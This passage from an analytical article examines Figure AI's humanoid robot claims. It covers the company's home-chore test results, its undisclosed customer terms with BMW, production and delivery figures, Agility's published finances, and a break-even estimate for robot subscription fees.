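Figure ran the home test itself, and all the homes were in one region. Adcock posted four hours of video, probably only a small part of the 420 trials, so viewers could not check the results as they could with a continuous stream. The headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) refers to competitors who thought the model could not generalise at all. If that were literally true, a success rate of 56% against 8% would be hard to explain, but it would be reasonable to doubt whether the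 model would work in other regions or on untrained chores.

Figure has not published a similar test for packages. It could run the May policy on several unfamiliar conveyors, with different lighting and parcels, and count the packages placed correctly in the first hour at each. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Adcock has since promised robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen. Demonstrating that would combine the two kinds of test.

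### Costs and paying customers

Figure has not named a customer for package sorting. The customer it has discussed most is BMW, which Adcock called the company's first commercial customer. Figure's 2024 announcement described a staged agreement based on milestones, but neither company disclosed the deal's price or length, Del Rey reported. Without those terms, it is hard to tell whether BMW pays for finished work or mainly supports an experiment.

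The company's November 2026 update was similarly incomplete. Adcock told employees that a Figure 03 cost 90% less than its predecessor, according to Koetsier. His summary gives no price for either robot and no revenue or customer count. Figure had more than $2 billion in cash, so it can carry on for some time without many sales. But Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that it has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power.

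Figure has built many robots, but how many do paid work is unknown. The Machine Herald, citing The Star, put production in May at 60 to 70 a week. Figure had delivered more than 350 by then and announced its 1,000th in early November. That implies an average of about 26 a week in between, or more if it reached 1,000 well before the announcement. Across the industry, the share doing paid work may be low. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies. Zhou thought most of the rest were for entertainment.

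Agility had to publish its accounts because it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and they give a rare look at the finances of such a business. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362, none of it from robot sales. It also reported a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, to ship in 2027, but the buyer is a related party, meaning it has ties to Agility. The order works out at $300,000 per robot, although the price may include software and support.

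Figure charges customers a monthly subscription, according to Sacra. Even without knowing the price, we can estimate the most a warehouse could sensibly pay. Suppose a worker costs $25 an hour, including taxes and benefits, and the robots work at the same speed.

| Position staffed | Hours a month | Cost of workers | Break-even fee per robot, with two robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift, five days a week | about 173 | about $4,300 | about $2,200 |
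| Around the clock | about 730 | about $18,250 | about $9,100 |

A customer could pay about four times as much per robot at a position that never closes as at one on the shorter schedule, because two robots can cover either if neither breaks down. This is probably Figure's best commercial reason for continuing past eight hours. The estimate leaves out maintenance and the wages of anyone who fetches fallen packages or frees a stuck robot, so the break-even fee would be lower. A customer could also pay twice as much per month for a fixed system that handles twice as many parcels at the same station, if enough parcels arrive to keep it busy.
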